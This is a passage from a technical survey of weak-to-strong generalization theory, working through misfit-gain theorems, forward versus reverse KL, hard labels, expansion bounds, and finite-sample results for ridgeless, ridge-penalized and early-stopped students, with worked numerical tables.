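With *c* classes instead of two, the error term is O(√(*c*/*k*)), so halving it takes four times as many predictors. At zero misfit, this bound alone would allow the student to be slightly worse than its supervisor, but again *s* = *w*, so the two perform equally. Adding predictors cannot make realizable labels unrealizable, because a mixture of *k* identical predictors is the same as one predictor. It can make unrealizable labels realizable, since a supervisor that no single logistic function reproduces may be an average of several.

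Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the recipe with *k* = 100. In synthetic tasks, gain and misfit were nearly equal, with more scatter at 100 classes. They then used GPT-2 to supervise three larger models from the same family on four language datasets. Larger students had a larger misfit and a lower test loss. However, the misfit consistently exceeded the gain, which the theorem would allow only within its error term. They attribute much of this gap to targets outside the strong class, since even students trained on true labels had a substantial test loss. When they replaced the true answers with the predictions of the best strong model, which makes the target realizable by construction, gain and misfit were much closer.

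### The two directions of KL divergence

Standard training minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(*w*‖*s*), with the label first, but the misfit theorem requires the reverse, KL(*s*‖*w*). To see the difference in the two-input task, suppose the student must assign the same probability to both inputs and the true probability is 0.9 on both. The student class is then convex and contains the target.

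| Weak labels | Training loss | Student | Misfit in that loss | Gain in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | forward, KL(*w*‖*s*) | 0.70 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | reverse, KL(*s*‖*w*) | 0.75 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | either | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The forward student averages the supervisor's probabilities, and the reverse student averages its log-odds. Only the reverse student's gain is as large as its misfit. When the labels are realizable, both directions have the same minimizer, so the two students are the same.

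Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently prove the reverse-KL bound for classifiers and explain why their proof fails for forward KL. Like the proof for squared loss, theirs considers a small step from the student towards the target. With reverse KL, the relevant term grows in proportion to the step, so it has the same sign for a small step as for the whole distance. This does not follow for forward KL, because the target appears inside a logarithm.

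An ordinary logistic student trained with forward KL does satisfy an exact identity. The log-odds functions it can represent form a linear space, and applying the Bregman theorem to log-odds instead of probabilities swaps the arguments of the divergence. If the target's log-odds are also linear in the strong features, then KL(*w*‖*g*) − KL(*s*‖*g*) = KL(*w*‖*s*) on average. The left-hand side differs from the usual gain in cross-entropy because it puts the target second instead of first. It is also undefined when the true labels are certain, because both divergences are then infinite.

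Another identity from Yao and colleagues needs no assumption about the model class or the training. The gain in cross-entropy is the average of ln(*s*/*w*), where *s* and *w* are the probabilities that the student and its supervisor give to the correct class. If the target is itself uncertain, the average also runs over its classes. The student gains where it gives the correct class more probability than its supervisor did. If *s* = *w* everywhere, the gain is zero.

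Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, bound how far the two models' losses can differ:

|KL(*g*‖*s*) − KL(*g*‖*w*)| ≤ *C* √KL(*w*‖*s*).

This holds for any target, and the reverse-KL paper shows that the misfit under the square root can be measured in either direction. Zero misfit in either direction therefore forces equal losses. For small positive misfits, however, the bound is extremely loose. The smaller of the paper's two constants, proved for the limit on improvement, is √2/γ, where γ is the smallest probability that the models may output. With γ = 0.001, the value in the paper's experiments, the constant is about 1,400. No KL loss can then exceed ln 1000, or about 6.9, so the bound is uninformative unless the misfit is below about 0.00002.

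The same group's bound on calibration is more usable. A classifier is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives a class 80% probability, 80% belong to that class. Yao and colleagues sum the average deviation from this ideal over the classes, which gives a calibration error between 0 and 2. They prove that the student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most 2√(1 − e^(−KL(*w*‖*s*))). If the misfit is 0.01, the two errors can differ by at most about 0.2. If it is zero, they are equal, so a student that copies an overconfident supervisor is just as overconfident.

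The third result, the reverse-KL misfit bound, is for regression. Each model's outputs are normalized into a probability distribution over the inputs, and these distributions are compared. The target must again lie in a convex class, and a version for forward KL needs an additional assumption. With realizable weak labels the result is the same as for classifiers, because normalized outputs with zero divergence are identical.

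Reverse cross-entropy is an exception to the general argument. Reversing the arguments of cross-entropy gives KL(*s*‖*w*) plus the entropy of the student's output, so the student can lower its loss by becoming more certain. For a label of 0.8, a prediction of 0.8 has a loss of 0.50, while a prediction of 1 has a loss of 0.22. A logistic student with realizable soft labels therefore multiplies the supervisor's log-odds by an ever larger factor instead of copying them, which drives every probability towards 0 or 1. Its predicted classes, and so its accuracy, stay the same as the supervisor's, but its cross-entropy on true labels can become much worse because it is nearly certain of the supervisor's mistakes.

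In practice, students rarely fit soft labels exactly, so the choice between forward and reverse KL can matter. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on two datasets of human preferences, and reverse KL produced a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12 comparisons. On the larger Qwen2.5 models, the advantage was between 0.07 and 0.22 percentage points.

### Hard labels

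A supervisor often gives the student only its predicted class, as in a linear-probe test by Burns and colleagues. Let *w* now be the supervisor's linear score, and let the hard label be sign(*w*), which is +1 or −1. Even if *w* lies in *S*, sign(*w*) does not, because a linear function of continuous features takes more than two values. A student that fits hard labels by least squares therefore has a positive misfit.

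Suppose the strong features are Gaussian with mean zero, and scale *w* to have variance 1. Any linear function of the features that is uncorrelated with *w* is also independent of it, and so has an average product of zero with sign(*w*). The best linear fit must then be a multiple of *w*. The multiplier is E[*w* · sign(*w*)] = E|*w*|, which for a standard Gaussian is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The student is *s* = √(2/π) · *w*, and its misfit is

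E[(sign(*w*) − *s*)²] = 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36.

This is a large misfit for labels whose average square is 1, but *s* and *w* have the same sign on every input, so the student makes the same classification mistakes as its supervisor and its PGR is zero.

The misfit theorem for squared loss does not apply here, because its assumption of a realizable target fails: the true class is also +1 or −1, and no linear function can reproduce it. Suppose the true class is sign(*u*), where *u* is another linear function with variance 1. The results then depend on the correlation between *u* and *w*:

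| Correlation of *u* and *w* | Accuracy of both models | Weak error | Student error | Gain in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 85.6% | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.36 | −0.36 |

The misfit is 0.36 in every row, but the gain in squared error can be positive or negative. A positive gain comes from shrinking the outputs, which reduces the squared error on wrong answers without correcting any of them. A realizable target would not improve the accuracy either. If the target were the linear score *u*, the theorem would apply and the squared error would fall by exactly 0.36, but the signs would not change.

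The exact agreement in sign depends on the Gaussian assumption. With skewed features, a linear function can be uncorrelated with *w* and still be correlated with sign(*w*). The best fit then tilts away from *w* and some predicted classes change, which can make the student more or less accurate. A logistic student trained on the same hard labels by cross-entropy avoids this problem, because scaling up *w* brings its loss arbitrarily close to zero, and in the limit it predicts the supervisor's class on every input.

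For accuracy, the natural misfit is the share of inputs on which the student and supervisor predict different classes. With two classes, each disagreement either corrects one of the supervisor's mistakes or introduces a new one. The misfit is the share of corrections plus the share of new mistakes, and the gain in accuracy is the first minus the second. If the misfit is zero, so is the gain, but when the misfit is large, accuracy can rise or fall.

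### The expansion bound

Lang and colleagues give conditions under which corrections outnumber new mistakes. Within one true class, the supervisor mislabels a share α of the inputs, with α below one half. Each input has neighbors, such as paraphrases of a text. A student is robust at an input if it gives the input and all its neighbors the same class.

The main condition, called expansion, requires mislabeled inputs to lie close to correctly labeled ones. It has a factor *c* and a threshold *q*, and it applies to each student in the strong class through the correctly labeled inputs on which that student is both right and robust. If their share of all correctly labeled inputs exceeds *q*, their neighbors must include more than *c* times that share of the mislabeled inputs.

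Let *N* be the share of inputs on which the trained student is not robust. If expansion holds with *q* below ¾(1 − 2α), and the student disagrees with the weak label or is not robust on at most a share (1 − α + 3*c*α)/4 of the inputs, then

student's error rate ≤ disagreement + α(1 − 3*c*/2) + 2α*N*/(1 − 2α).

For a perfectly robust student that never disagrees with the weak labels, the right-hand side would be α(1 − 3*c*/2), which is less than α. But any student that never disagrees with the weak labels has an error rate of exactly α, so it cannot meet the theorem's conditions.

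The proof shows why this remains true when *N* is positive. Suppose the student is right and robust at a correctly labeled input that has a mislabeled neighbor. By robustness, the student gives the neighbor the same class, which is correct, so it disagrees with the neighbor's weak label. Expansion guarantees that such neighbors exist. A student that copies the weak labels exactly gives each of them the wrong class, so it is not robust at the correctly labeled inputs next to them.

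If the supervisor's labeling function lies in the strong class, expansion must also hold for the supervisor itself. By the same reasoning, no input at which the supervisor is right and robust has a mislabeled neighbor. Expansion therefore fails if such inputs make up more than a share *q* of the correctly labeled ones, and the theorem then doesn't apply to any student in the class. Lang and colleagues write that their assumptions are meant to capture whatever structure prevents a student from fitting its teacher exactly, whether that comes from the student's class or from how the student is trained.

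They illustrate the difference with movie reviews. The supervisor labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. A student whose only inputs are word counts can copy this rule by scoring each review as its count of "incredible" minus its count of "horrible", scaled up, and ignoring all other words. It then fits every weak label, so it corrects none of the supervisor's errors.

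The student in their experiment was instead a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a model that represents the meaning of sentences, and it could not fit the labels exactly. For negative reviews, the supervisor's error rate was 11%. The student disagreed with 12% of the weak labels, and its own error rate was 4%, close to the bound of 5%. For positive reviews, where the measured expansion was weaker, the student disagreed with 29% of the labels, but its error rate was 35%, compared with the supervisor's 33%. (The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.)

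## Finite-sample theorems for students without regularization

The population theorems assume unlimited weak labels. A real student trains on a finite number *n* of them, which may not be enough to determine its *d* weights. In that case, the student can match every label it trained on and still differ from its supervisor on other inputs, where it may be more or less accurate.

The simplest student without regularization uses ridgeless regression, which is least squares with no penalty on the weights. When several weight settings fit the labels equally well, it uses the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent on a linear layer converges to the same solution if the weights start at zero.

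### At least as many labels as features

Each weak label gives one linear equation for the student's weights. If *n* ≥ *d* and the features are Gaussian and none is redundant, the equations have at most one solution with probability 1. When the weak labels are realizable, the supervisor's own weights solve all the equations, so the student learns those weights. Zeinalpour and Najafi state as a proposition that the student then copies its supervisor and the gain is zero. With 100 features, for example, the gain is zero for any number of labels from 100 up.

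The labels may also contain random noise. A human rater may be inconsistent, for example, or a language model may sample its answers. Suppose each label has independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The student's weights are then the supervisor's weights plus an error from fitting the noise. This error is unrelated to the supervisor's own mistakes, so the two average squared errors add. For Gaussian features and *n* > *d* + 1,

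average student error = weak error + σ²*d*/(*n* − *d* − 1).

With 100 features, the extra error is 10σ² at 111 labels, σ² at 201 and 0.1σ² at 1,101. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024) derive the large-*d* version, σ²*d*/(*n* − *d*), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*.

The weak error here is the error of the supervisor's underlying function, without the noise. A rater's individual verdicts have an additional error of σ². The student is more accurate than an individual verdict when *n* > 2*d* + 1, because it averages the noise over many labels, but it is less accurate than the average of many verdicts on the same input.

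### When the weak features lie inside the strong ones

Dong and colleagues also study students with *n* ≥ *d*, but let the supervisor's features differ from the student's. The supervisor has *d*<sub>w</sub> feature dimensions and learns by ridgeless regression from *m* true labels with noise variance σ². The overlap *k* between the two feature spaces is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between them, so *k* is zero if the spaces are orthogonal and *d*<sub>w</sub> if the weak space lies inside the strong one.

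Their main theorem concerns variance, the part of the error that comes from noise in the *m* true labels. For Gaussian features and *m* > *d*<sub>w</sub> + 1,

supervisor variance = σ²*d*<sub>w</sub>/(*m* − *d*<sub>w</sub> − 1),

student variance = σ²[*k* + (*d*/*n*)(*d*<sub>w</sub> − *k*)]/(*m* − *d*<sub>w</sub> − 1).

As described earlier, only the variance outside the overlap shrinks. Take *d* = 100, *d*<sub>w</sub> = 50 and *m* = 151. In units of σ², the variances are:

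| Overlap *k* | Supervisor | Student, *n* = 1,000 | Student, *n* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.2525 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With an overlap of 50, the supervisor's features are nested in the student's, so the supervisor's labels are realizable and the formula no longer depends on *n*. Dong and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the PGR. With unlimited weak labels and negligible approximation error, the bound is 1 − *k*/*d*<sub>w</sub>, which is zero here.

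The rest of the error is bias, which comes mainly from the part of the target that the features cannot express. The theorem only bounds the student's bias from above, by the supervisor's bias plus the strong model's approximation error. When the weak space lies inside the strong one, the student and supervisor are the same function, so their biases are equal and the bound is not needed.

Dong and colleagues measure these errors on the *n* weakly labeled inputs. On new inputs, the student would reduce variance somewhat less if *n* were close to *d*.

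In synthetic tests, they set *d* = 100 and *d*<sub>w</sub> = 200, with overlaps of 10, 50 and 90. At *n* = 1,000, the formula predicts that the student keeps about 15%, 33% and 51% of the supervisor's variance. The measured errors agreed with the theory. When they reduced the noise variance from 0.01 to 0.0004, which is about the size of the approximation errors, the student could fail to beat its supervisor. This supports their view that the gain in these tests comes from reducing variance.

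They also trained models to estimate people's ages from photographs, with the image model CLIP as the student and five ResNets as supervisors. The PGR tended to be higher when the estimated overlap was a smaller share of *d*<sub>w</sub>. This is weak evidence for the role of overlap, because the student and supervisor have different numbers of features and the researchers matched them using a random matrix. The expected estimate is then the product of the two intrinsic dimensions divided by the larger number of features, whether or not the models' features are related. Adding noise to the true labels raised the PGR, which is more convincing because this test does not depend on the overlap estimate.

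Liu, Dong and Lei (2026), in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?*, extend the analysis to inputs from a majority and a minority group, whose proportions may differ between the supervisor's labeled data and the student's unlabeled data. If the two models represent the groups differently, this mismatch can make the student worse than its supervisor, for example when the minority makes up 40% of the labeled data but 10% of the unlabeled data and the groups are far enough apart. If the two models have the same features, the unlabeled share cancels out of the formula and the gain is zero for every mixture, so rebalancing the unlabeled data can't make the student better than its supervisor.

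### Fewer labels than features

When *n* < *d*, many weight settings fit the labels exactly, because changing the student's weights in a direction orthogonal to all *n* training feature vectors does not affect its training predictions. The smallest-norm solution has no component in these directions, so the student's weights are the projection of the supervisor's weights onto the *n*-dimensional space spanned by the training feature vectors.

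Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean zero and variance 1, and the student trains on a single input whose features are (1, 1). The supervisor's weights are (3, 1), so the label is 4. The student learns the weights (2, 2), which have the smallest norm of all weights that give this label. Its misfit on the training input is zero, but its weights differ from the supervisor's by (−1, 1), so its misfit over the population is (−1)² + 1² = 2.

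The gain depends on the target:

| Target's weights | Weak error | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (3, 1) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| (4, 0) | 2 | 8 | −6 |

All three targets are realizable, so the gain would equal the population misfit of 2 in every row if the population theorem applied. It doesn't apply because one label wasn't enough to find the projection of the supervisor onto *S*, which is the supervisor itself.

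A developer who measured misfit only on the training inputs would get zero here and might wrongly conclude that the student had copied its supervisor. The developer could discover the mistake by measuring misfit on new inputs, but still couldn't tell which model was better without true labels.

### Equal feature variances

The expected gain has a simple formula when the features are Gaussian and uncorrelated with equal variance, which we scale to 1. Let β be the target's weights and β + *e* the supervisor's, so that *e* is the error in the supervisor's weights. The weak error is then ‖*e*‖², the sum of the squared entries of *e*.

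Let Π be the projection onto the space spanned by the training feature vectors. The student's weights are Π(β + *e*), and their difference from the target's weights is

Π(β + *e*) − β = Π*e* − (β − Πβ).

The two parts on the right are orthogonal, so

student error = ‖Π*e*‖² + ‖β − Πβ‖².

The first part is the supervisor's error that the student keeps, and the second is the part of the target that it loses. The weak error splits in the same way into ‖Π*e*‖² + ‖*e* − Π*e*‖². Subtracting gives

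gain = ‖*e* − Π*e*‖² − ‖β − Πβ‖².

Because the features have equal variance, the training feature vectors have no preferred direction. On average, the projection keeps a fraction *n*/*d* of any fixed vector's squared length and removes the rest. Therefore

expected gain = (1 − *n*/*d*)(‖*e*‖² − ‖β‖²).

When *d* = 100, *n* = 50, ‖β‖² = 1 and ‖*e*‖² = 0.4, the projection removes half of the supervisor's error (0.2) but also half of the target (0.5). The student's error is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, compared with the supervisor's 0.4, so the gain is −0.3. With 75 labels the gain is −0.15, and with 100 it is zero.

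A model that predicts zero for every input has error ‖β‖². With equal variances, the student therefore beats its supervisor on average only if the supervisor is worse than predicting zero. Zeinalpour and Najafi make the stronger claim that, with equal variances, a gain requires an explicit penalty on the weights. This holds in their model when the noise variance stays fixed as *d* grows, but not for every finite *d*. With 400 features, target weights of variance 1 and a supervisor trained on 200 true labels, predicting zero beats the supervisor once the noise variance exceeds 199. That is a lot of noise, but only about half the target's own variance of 400.

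### Unequal feature variances

If some features vary more than others, the training feature vectors tend to point along the high-variance ones. Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that the projection keeps, on average, at least as large a share of a high-variance direction as of a low-variance one. The shares lie strictly between 0 and 1 and add up to *n*. If the target lies in high-variance features and the supervisor's error in low-variance ones, the student can therefore keep most of the target and remove most of the error.

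For example, suppose there are 10 features with variance 1 and 10,000 with variance 0.0001. The target depends only on the 10 high-variance features and has variance 1. The supervisor has the correct weights on these features, but it also has nonzero weights on the other 10,000, which give it an error of 0.4. The student trains on 100 labels.

A hundred labels can't determine 10,000 weights, so the supervisor's mistakes act like random noise in the student's training. The student estimates the 10 important weights from 100 noisy labels, which averages out about nine tenths of the noise. Its error is about 0.05, a gain of 0.35, even though the weak labels are realizable and the student fits every one. If the student were trained on at least 10,010 labels, it would copy the supervisor and the gain would be zero.

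If the target and the error swap places, the result is much worse than with equal variances. The target now has variance 1 spread over the 10,000 low-variance features, and the supervisor's error of 0.4 lies in the 10 higher-variance features. The student keeps the supervisor's error and loses nearly all of the target, so its error is about 1.5.

### An error formula for the student

Ildiz and colleagues derive a formula that covers both cases. The student and supervisor belong to the same linear class, and the supervisor can have any weights. The formula becomes exact as *n* and *d* grow in proportion, with *n* < *d*.

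Let λ<sub>i</sub> be the variance of feature *i*, with the features uncorrelated. First find the number τ for which the sum of λ<sub>i</sub>/(λ<sub>i</sub> + τ) over all features equals *n*. Then define

ζ<sub>i</sub> = τ/(λ<sub>i</sub> + τ) and Ω = (1/*n*) Σ (1 − ζ<sub>i</sub>)².

On average, the student keeps a share 1 − ζ<sub>i</sub> of the supervisor's weight on feature *i*, so ζ<sub>i</sub> is close to 0 for high-variance features and close to 1 for low-variance ones. If the supervisor's weights are *b*<sub>i</sub> and the labels have noise variance σ², then

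student error = Σ λ<sub>i</sub>[(1 − ζ<sub>i</sub>)*b*<sub>i</sub> − β<sub>i</sub>]² + [Ω/(1 − Ω)] × [σ² + Σ λ<sub>i</sub>ζ<sub>i</sub>²*b*<sub>i</sub>²].

The first sum compares the weights the student keeps with the target's. In the second term, the parts of the supervisor's function that the student cannot determine add to the label noise. Each unit of noise causes Ω/(1 − Ω) units of error.

Now write *b*<sub>i</sub> = β<sub>i</sub> + *e*<sub>i</sub>. If there is no label noise and the supervisor's errors are unrelated to the target's weights, subtracting the student error from the weak error gives

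gain = Σ λ<sub>i</sub>*e*<sub>i</sub>²ζ<sub>i</sub>[2 − ζ<sub>i</sub>/(1 − Ω)] − Σ λ<sub>i</sub>β<sub>i</sub>²ζ<sub>i</sub>²/(1 − Ω).

With equal variances, ζ<sub>i</sub> = 1 − *n*/*d* and Ω = *n*/*d*, and this formula reduces to the earlier one. In the example with 10 high-variance features, Ω is about 0.11 and the student error is 0.047. The student does not always remove an error, even in low-variance features. If ζ<sub>i</sub> is close to 1 and Ω is greater than ½, the bracket in the first sum is negative, and the student increases the supervisor's error.

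### Weak labels compared with true labels

Ildiz and colleagues use their formula to find the supervisor that produces the best student. When *n* > *d*, the best supervisor gives the true answers. When *n* < *d*, it usually doesn't, because the student shrinks whatever weights it learns from. The best supervisor then exaggerates the target's weights on high-variance features to offset the shrinkage, and reduces the weights on low-variance features because these mostly act as noise. It equals the target only if all the features have the same variance.

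They then consider a case of nested features, in which the supervisor has the target's exact weights on some features and ignores the others. Leaving out feature *i* adds λ<sub>i</sub>β<sub>i</sub>² to the error, the whole contribution of that feature. But it also removes λ<sub>i</sub>β<sub>i</sub>²ζ<sub>i</sub>²/(1 − Ω), the error that the feature would have caused in a student trained on true labels. Omitting it therefore helps when ζ<sub>i</sub>² > 1 − Ω.

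This result supports their claim that training on weak labels can outperform training on true labels with the same number of examples. The claim compares two students and does not mean that either student beats the supervisor. In fact, for a supervisor that only omits features,

student error = weak error + [σ²Ω + Σ λ<sub>i</sub>β<sub>i</sub>²ζ<sub>i</sub>²]/(1 − Ω),

where the sum runs over the features that the supervisor uses. The added term can't be negative, so the student never beats this supervisor on average.

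To see the difference in numbers, let the variance of feature *i* be 1/*i*² and its contribution to the target λ<sub>i</sub>β<sub>i</sub>² = 1/*i*<sup>1.5</sup>. Suppose there are 200 noiseless labels and far more than 200 features. The best supervisor of this kind uses the first 198 features or so. Evaluating the formula gives:

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.14 |
| Student trained on 200 weak labels | 0.19 |
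| Student trained on 200 true labels | 0.30 |

The student trained on weak labels is much better than the one trained on true labels, but its gain over the supervisor is −0.05. A developer who had access to the supervisor would do better to use it than to train either student.

Ildiz and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the choice of supervisor can help. If the variances and the target's contributions both fall as powers of *i*, as in the example, the error of a student trained on true labels falls as a power of *n*, and even the best possible supervisor doesn't change the exponent. In the example, both students' errors fall like 1/√*n*. Training on weak labels gives the same error as training on about two and a half times as many true labels, for any *n*, but halving the error takes four times as many labels of either kind. This scaling result also uses training on true labels as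 the baseline, so it doesn't rule out a student that beats its supervisor.

The paper's neural network experiment had the opposite outcome to the example. The researchers trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled images, using labels from three small convolutional networks. The student beat its supervisor in every case but did not beat a ResNet-50 trained on true labels. The researchers attribute the failure to beat true labels to the supervisors not omitting the right features. The student's gain over its supervisor doesn't test the linear theory, because the two were different networks and the weak labels may not have been realizable.

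### A gain for intermediate numbers of labels

Ildiz and colleagues analyze supervisors with arbitrary weights. Zeinalpour and Najafi instead analyze a supervisor that learned its weights by ridgeless regression on the same *d* features that the student uses. The supervisor trains on *m* < *d* noisy true labels, and the student trains on the supervisor's noiseless labels for *n* new inputs. Feature *i* has variance 1/*i*<sup>α</sup>, so the variances fall faster when α is larger. The target's weights are random with variance 1.

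They find that the student can beat its supervisor, but only when *n* < *d*. Ildiz and colleagues' formula helps explain why the result depends on α. Let *W* be the weak error, and suppose that *n* is large but much smaller than *m* and *d*. Most of the supervisor's error comes from noise in its training labels and is spread across roughly the first *m* directions. The student has far fewer labels and can't determine most of these directions, so the error acts as label noise with variance *W*. For these variances, Ω is close to (α − 1)/α, so each unit of noise causes α − 1 units of error. The student's error from this source is therefore about (α − 1)*W*.

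The student also loses part of the target, which costs about *c*/*n*<sup>α−1</sup>, where *c* = [π/(α sin(π/α))]<sup>α</sup>. Altogether,

gain ≈ (2 − α)*W* − *c*/*n*<sup>α−1</sup>.

If α < 2, the gain becomes positive once *n* exceeds

[*c*/((2 − α)*W*)]<sup>1/(α−1)</sup>.

This matches the threshold that Zeinalpour and Najafi derive for low noise. For α = 1.5, *c* is about 3.76, so the student needs about 57 labels to beat its supervisor when *W* = 1 and about 226 when *W* = 0.5. A more accurate supervisor is harder to beat because there is less error to remove, while the error from losing part of the target stays the same.

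If α > 2, the first term is negative because the student amplifies the noise. A gain is still possible when *n* is a large enough fraction of *d*. The student then determines more of the directions that contain the supervisor's error, so less of that error acts as amplified noise. The student also shrinks the part of the error that it keeps.

Zeinalpour and Najafi's theorem separates the case where *n* stays fixed as *d* grows from the case where *n* grows in proportion to *d*:

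| Decay of the variances | *n* fixed, low noise | *n* a fixed fraction of *d*, below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 < α < 2 | Loss at *n* = 1, gain once *n* is large enough | Gain at every fraction |
| 2 < α < 2.41 | No gain at any *n* | Gain above a critical fraction |

The critical fraction depends on α, the noise and the ratio of *d* to *m*. The theorem does not cover faster decay, and the authors only conjecture that other sets of unequal variances behave similarly. Their target also favors the student. Its weights all have the same typical size, so most of its variance lies in the high-variance features, which the student keeps best.

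They ran simulations with 400 features, 200 true labels for the supervisor and 1,000 trials per setting. The student beat its supervisor on average for the following numbers of weak labels:

| α | Noise variance | Values of *n* below 400 with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | Above about 17 |
| 1.8 | 2 | All |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | Above about 38 |
| 2.2 | 2 | Up to about 2, and above about 29 |

For 400 features, the theory predicts crossing points at about 15 in the first row, 34 in the third, and 4 and 28 in the last. In every setting, the gain shrinks to zero as *n* approaches 400.

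The last row has two separate intervals of *n* with a gain. The first, at very small *n*, occurs because the supervisor does worse than predicting zero everywhere. Its training labels are so noisy that its error is at least 2, while predicting zero gives an error equal to the target's variance, about 1.5. A student with no labels predicts zero, and a student with one or two labels stays close to that, so it beats the supervisor. As *n* grows, the student picks up more of the supervisor's error as noise, and the gain disappears until *n* reaches the second interval.

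The gains above 29 labels and in the low-noise settings are more interesting because they don't depend on the supervisor being worse than predicting zero. At α = 1.8 and a noise variance of 0.5, the supervisor's error is below the target's variance of about 1.9, and the student's error is lower still.

In a further model, Zeinalpour and Najafi give the student more features than the supervisor. Each feature is a random combination of the same *d* inputs, and the target depends only on a few high-variance inputs. There is no noise, and the supervisor trains on unlimited true labels, so its error comes only from having too few features. Take 400 inputs, 20 of which matter for the target, and a supervisor with 16 features. Their theorem gives these approximate ranges:

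| Student's features | Weak labels realizable? | Numbers of labels with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | Yes | 41 to 387 |
| 320 | No | 45 to 143, and above 649 |

With 800 features, the student can express every linear function of the inputs, including the supervisor's, so the gain disappears when there are enough labels. From 400 labels on, the student copies the supervisor exactly. With 320 features, the student can't copy the supervisor however many labels it sees. The gain disappears at intermediate numbers of labels but returns above 649 labels and remains as more are added.

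### When high-dimensional analyses promise no improvement

Given these results, the claim that high-dimensional analyses predict no improvement needs qualification. For realizable weak labels and ridgeless regression, the claim is true when *n* ≥ *d* and the features are not redundant. The gain is then exactly zero with noiseless labels and negative on average with noisy ones. When *n* < *d*, the claim also holds on average if all the features have equal variance and the supervisor is at least as good as predicting zero. It also holds for unequal variances if the supervisor's only mistake is to leave out features.

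The statement does not hold in general when *n* < *d*. If the features have unequal variances and the supervisor's error lies mostly in the low-variance ones, the student can fit every realizable label and still clearly outperform its supervisor. Ildiz and colleagues' scaling result does not contradict this, because it compares training on weak labels with training on true labels.

Whether *n* < *d* describes a real student depends on how it trains. A linear layer on a few thousand frozen features may easily have more labels than features, and it is then expected to copy its supervisor exactly. Full finetuning adjusts far more weights than there are labels. Dong and colleagues treat it as approximately linear regression with one feature for each adjustable weight, but they argue that only a few directions matter. If so, *n* should be compared with the number of those directions, and a finetuned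 student may also have enough labels to copy its supervisor almost exactly. Early stopping and weight penalties can prevent copying even when *n* is much larger than *d*.

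## Theorems for students that are regularized or stopped early

A student with enough realizable labels copies its supervisor only if training continues until the fit is exact. Two common practices prevent this. A ridge penalty adds κ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, and early stopping ends gradient descent before it converges. (The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which rewards a student for trusting its own predictions, also discourages copying.)

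Suppose that the features are uncorrelated, that feature *i* has variance λ<sub>i</sub>, and that the student has unlimited weak labels and starts from zero weights. Both practices then multiply the supervisor's weight on feature *i* by a factor *t*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1:

ridge penalty κ: *t*<sub>i</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub>/(λ<sub>i</sub> + κ),

stopping at time *T*: *t*<sub>i</sub> = 1 − e<sup>−λ<sub>i</sub>*T*</sup>.

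The factor is smallest for low-variance features. It approaches 1 for every feature as κ goes to zero or *T* grows, and the student then becomes a copy of the weak teacher.

### Noise and omission

Suppose a single feature has variance 1 and the target's coefficient on it is *f*. The supervisor's coefficient is *f* + *e*, where the error *e* has mean zero and variance *v* and is unrelated to *f*. The error is noise in that it comes from accidents of the supervisor's training. But the supervisor applies the same wrong coefficient to every input, so collecting more weak labels doesn't average the error out.

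The student learns the coefficient *t*(*f* + *e*), which differs from the target's by *te* − (1 − *t*)*f*. Its average squared error is *t*²*v* + (1 − *t*)²*f*², and the weak error is *v*, so

expected gain = *v* − *t*²*v* − (1 − *t*)²*f*² = (1 − *t*)[(1 + *t*)*v* − (1 − *t*)*f*²].

With *f* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, the weak error is 0.50 and the results are:

| Shrinkage factor *t* | Student error | Expected gain |
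|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | −0.16 |

Every factor between one third and 1 gives a gain on average. Slight shrinkage helps because the noise removed is proportional to 1 − *t*, while the damage to the target is proportional to (1 − *t*)². Individual supervisors can still lose. A factor of 0.8 reduces the error of a supervisor whose coefficient is 1.5, but increases the error of one whose coefficient is 0.5, which was already too small.

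If the supervisor ignores the feature, the supervisor's coefficient is 0 and the student's is *t* × 0 = 0. Both models then have an error of *f*² for every *t*, so shrinkage cannot restore a feature that the supervisor left out. In the essay-grading example, if the supervisor ignores grammar and has a noisy weight on argument, the student can correct some of the noise but still ignores grammar.

### The cross term

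Li and Cai derive an identity that covers both cases. Let H be any linear learning rule, so that the student is *s* = H*w*, and let *e* = *w* − *g* be the supervisor's mistake. Ridge regression and early stopping from zero weights both qualify if the developer sets the penalty or stopping time without looking at the labels. Since *s* − *g* = H*e* − (*g* − H*g*), expanding the square gives

gain = ‖*e*‖² − ‖H*e*‖² − ‖*g* − H*g*‖² + 2⟨H*e*, *g* − H*g*⟩.

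The first two terms measure how much of the supervisor's mistake the rule removes. The third is the error the rule would make on true labels. The last, the cross term, is zero for projections and otherwise depends on how the supervisor's mistake aligns with the target.

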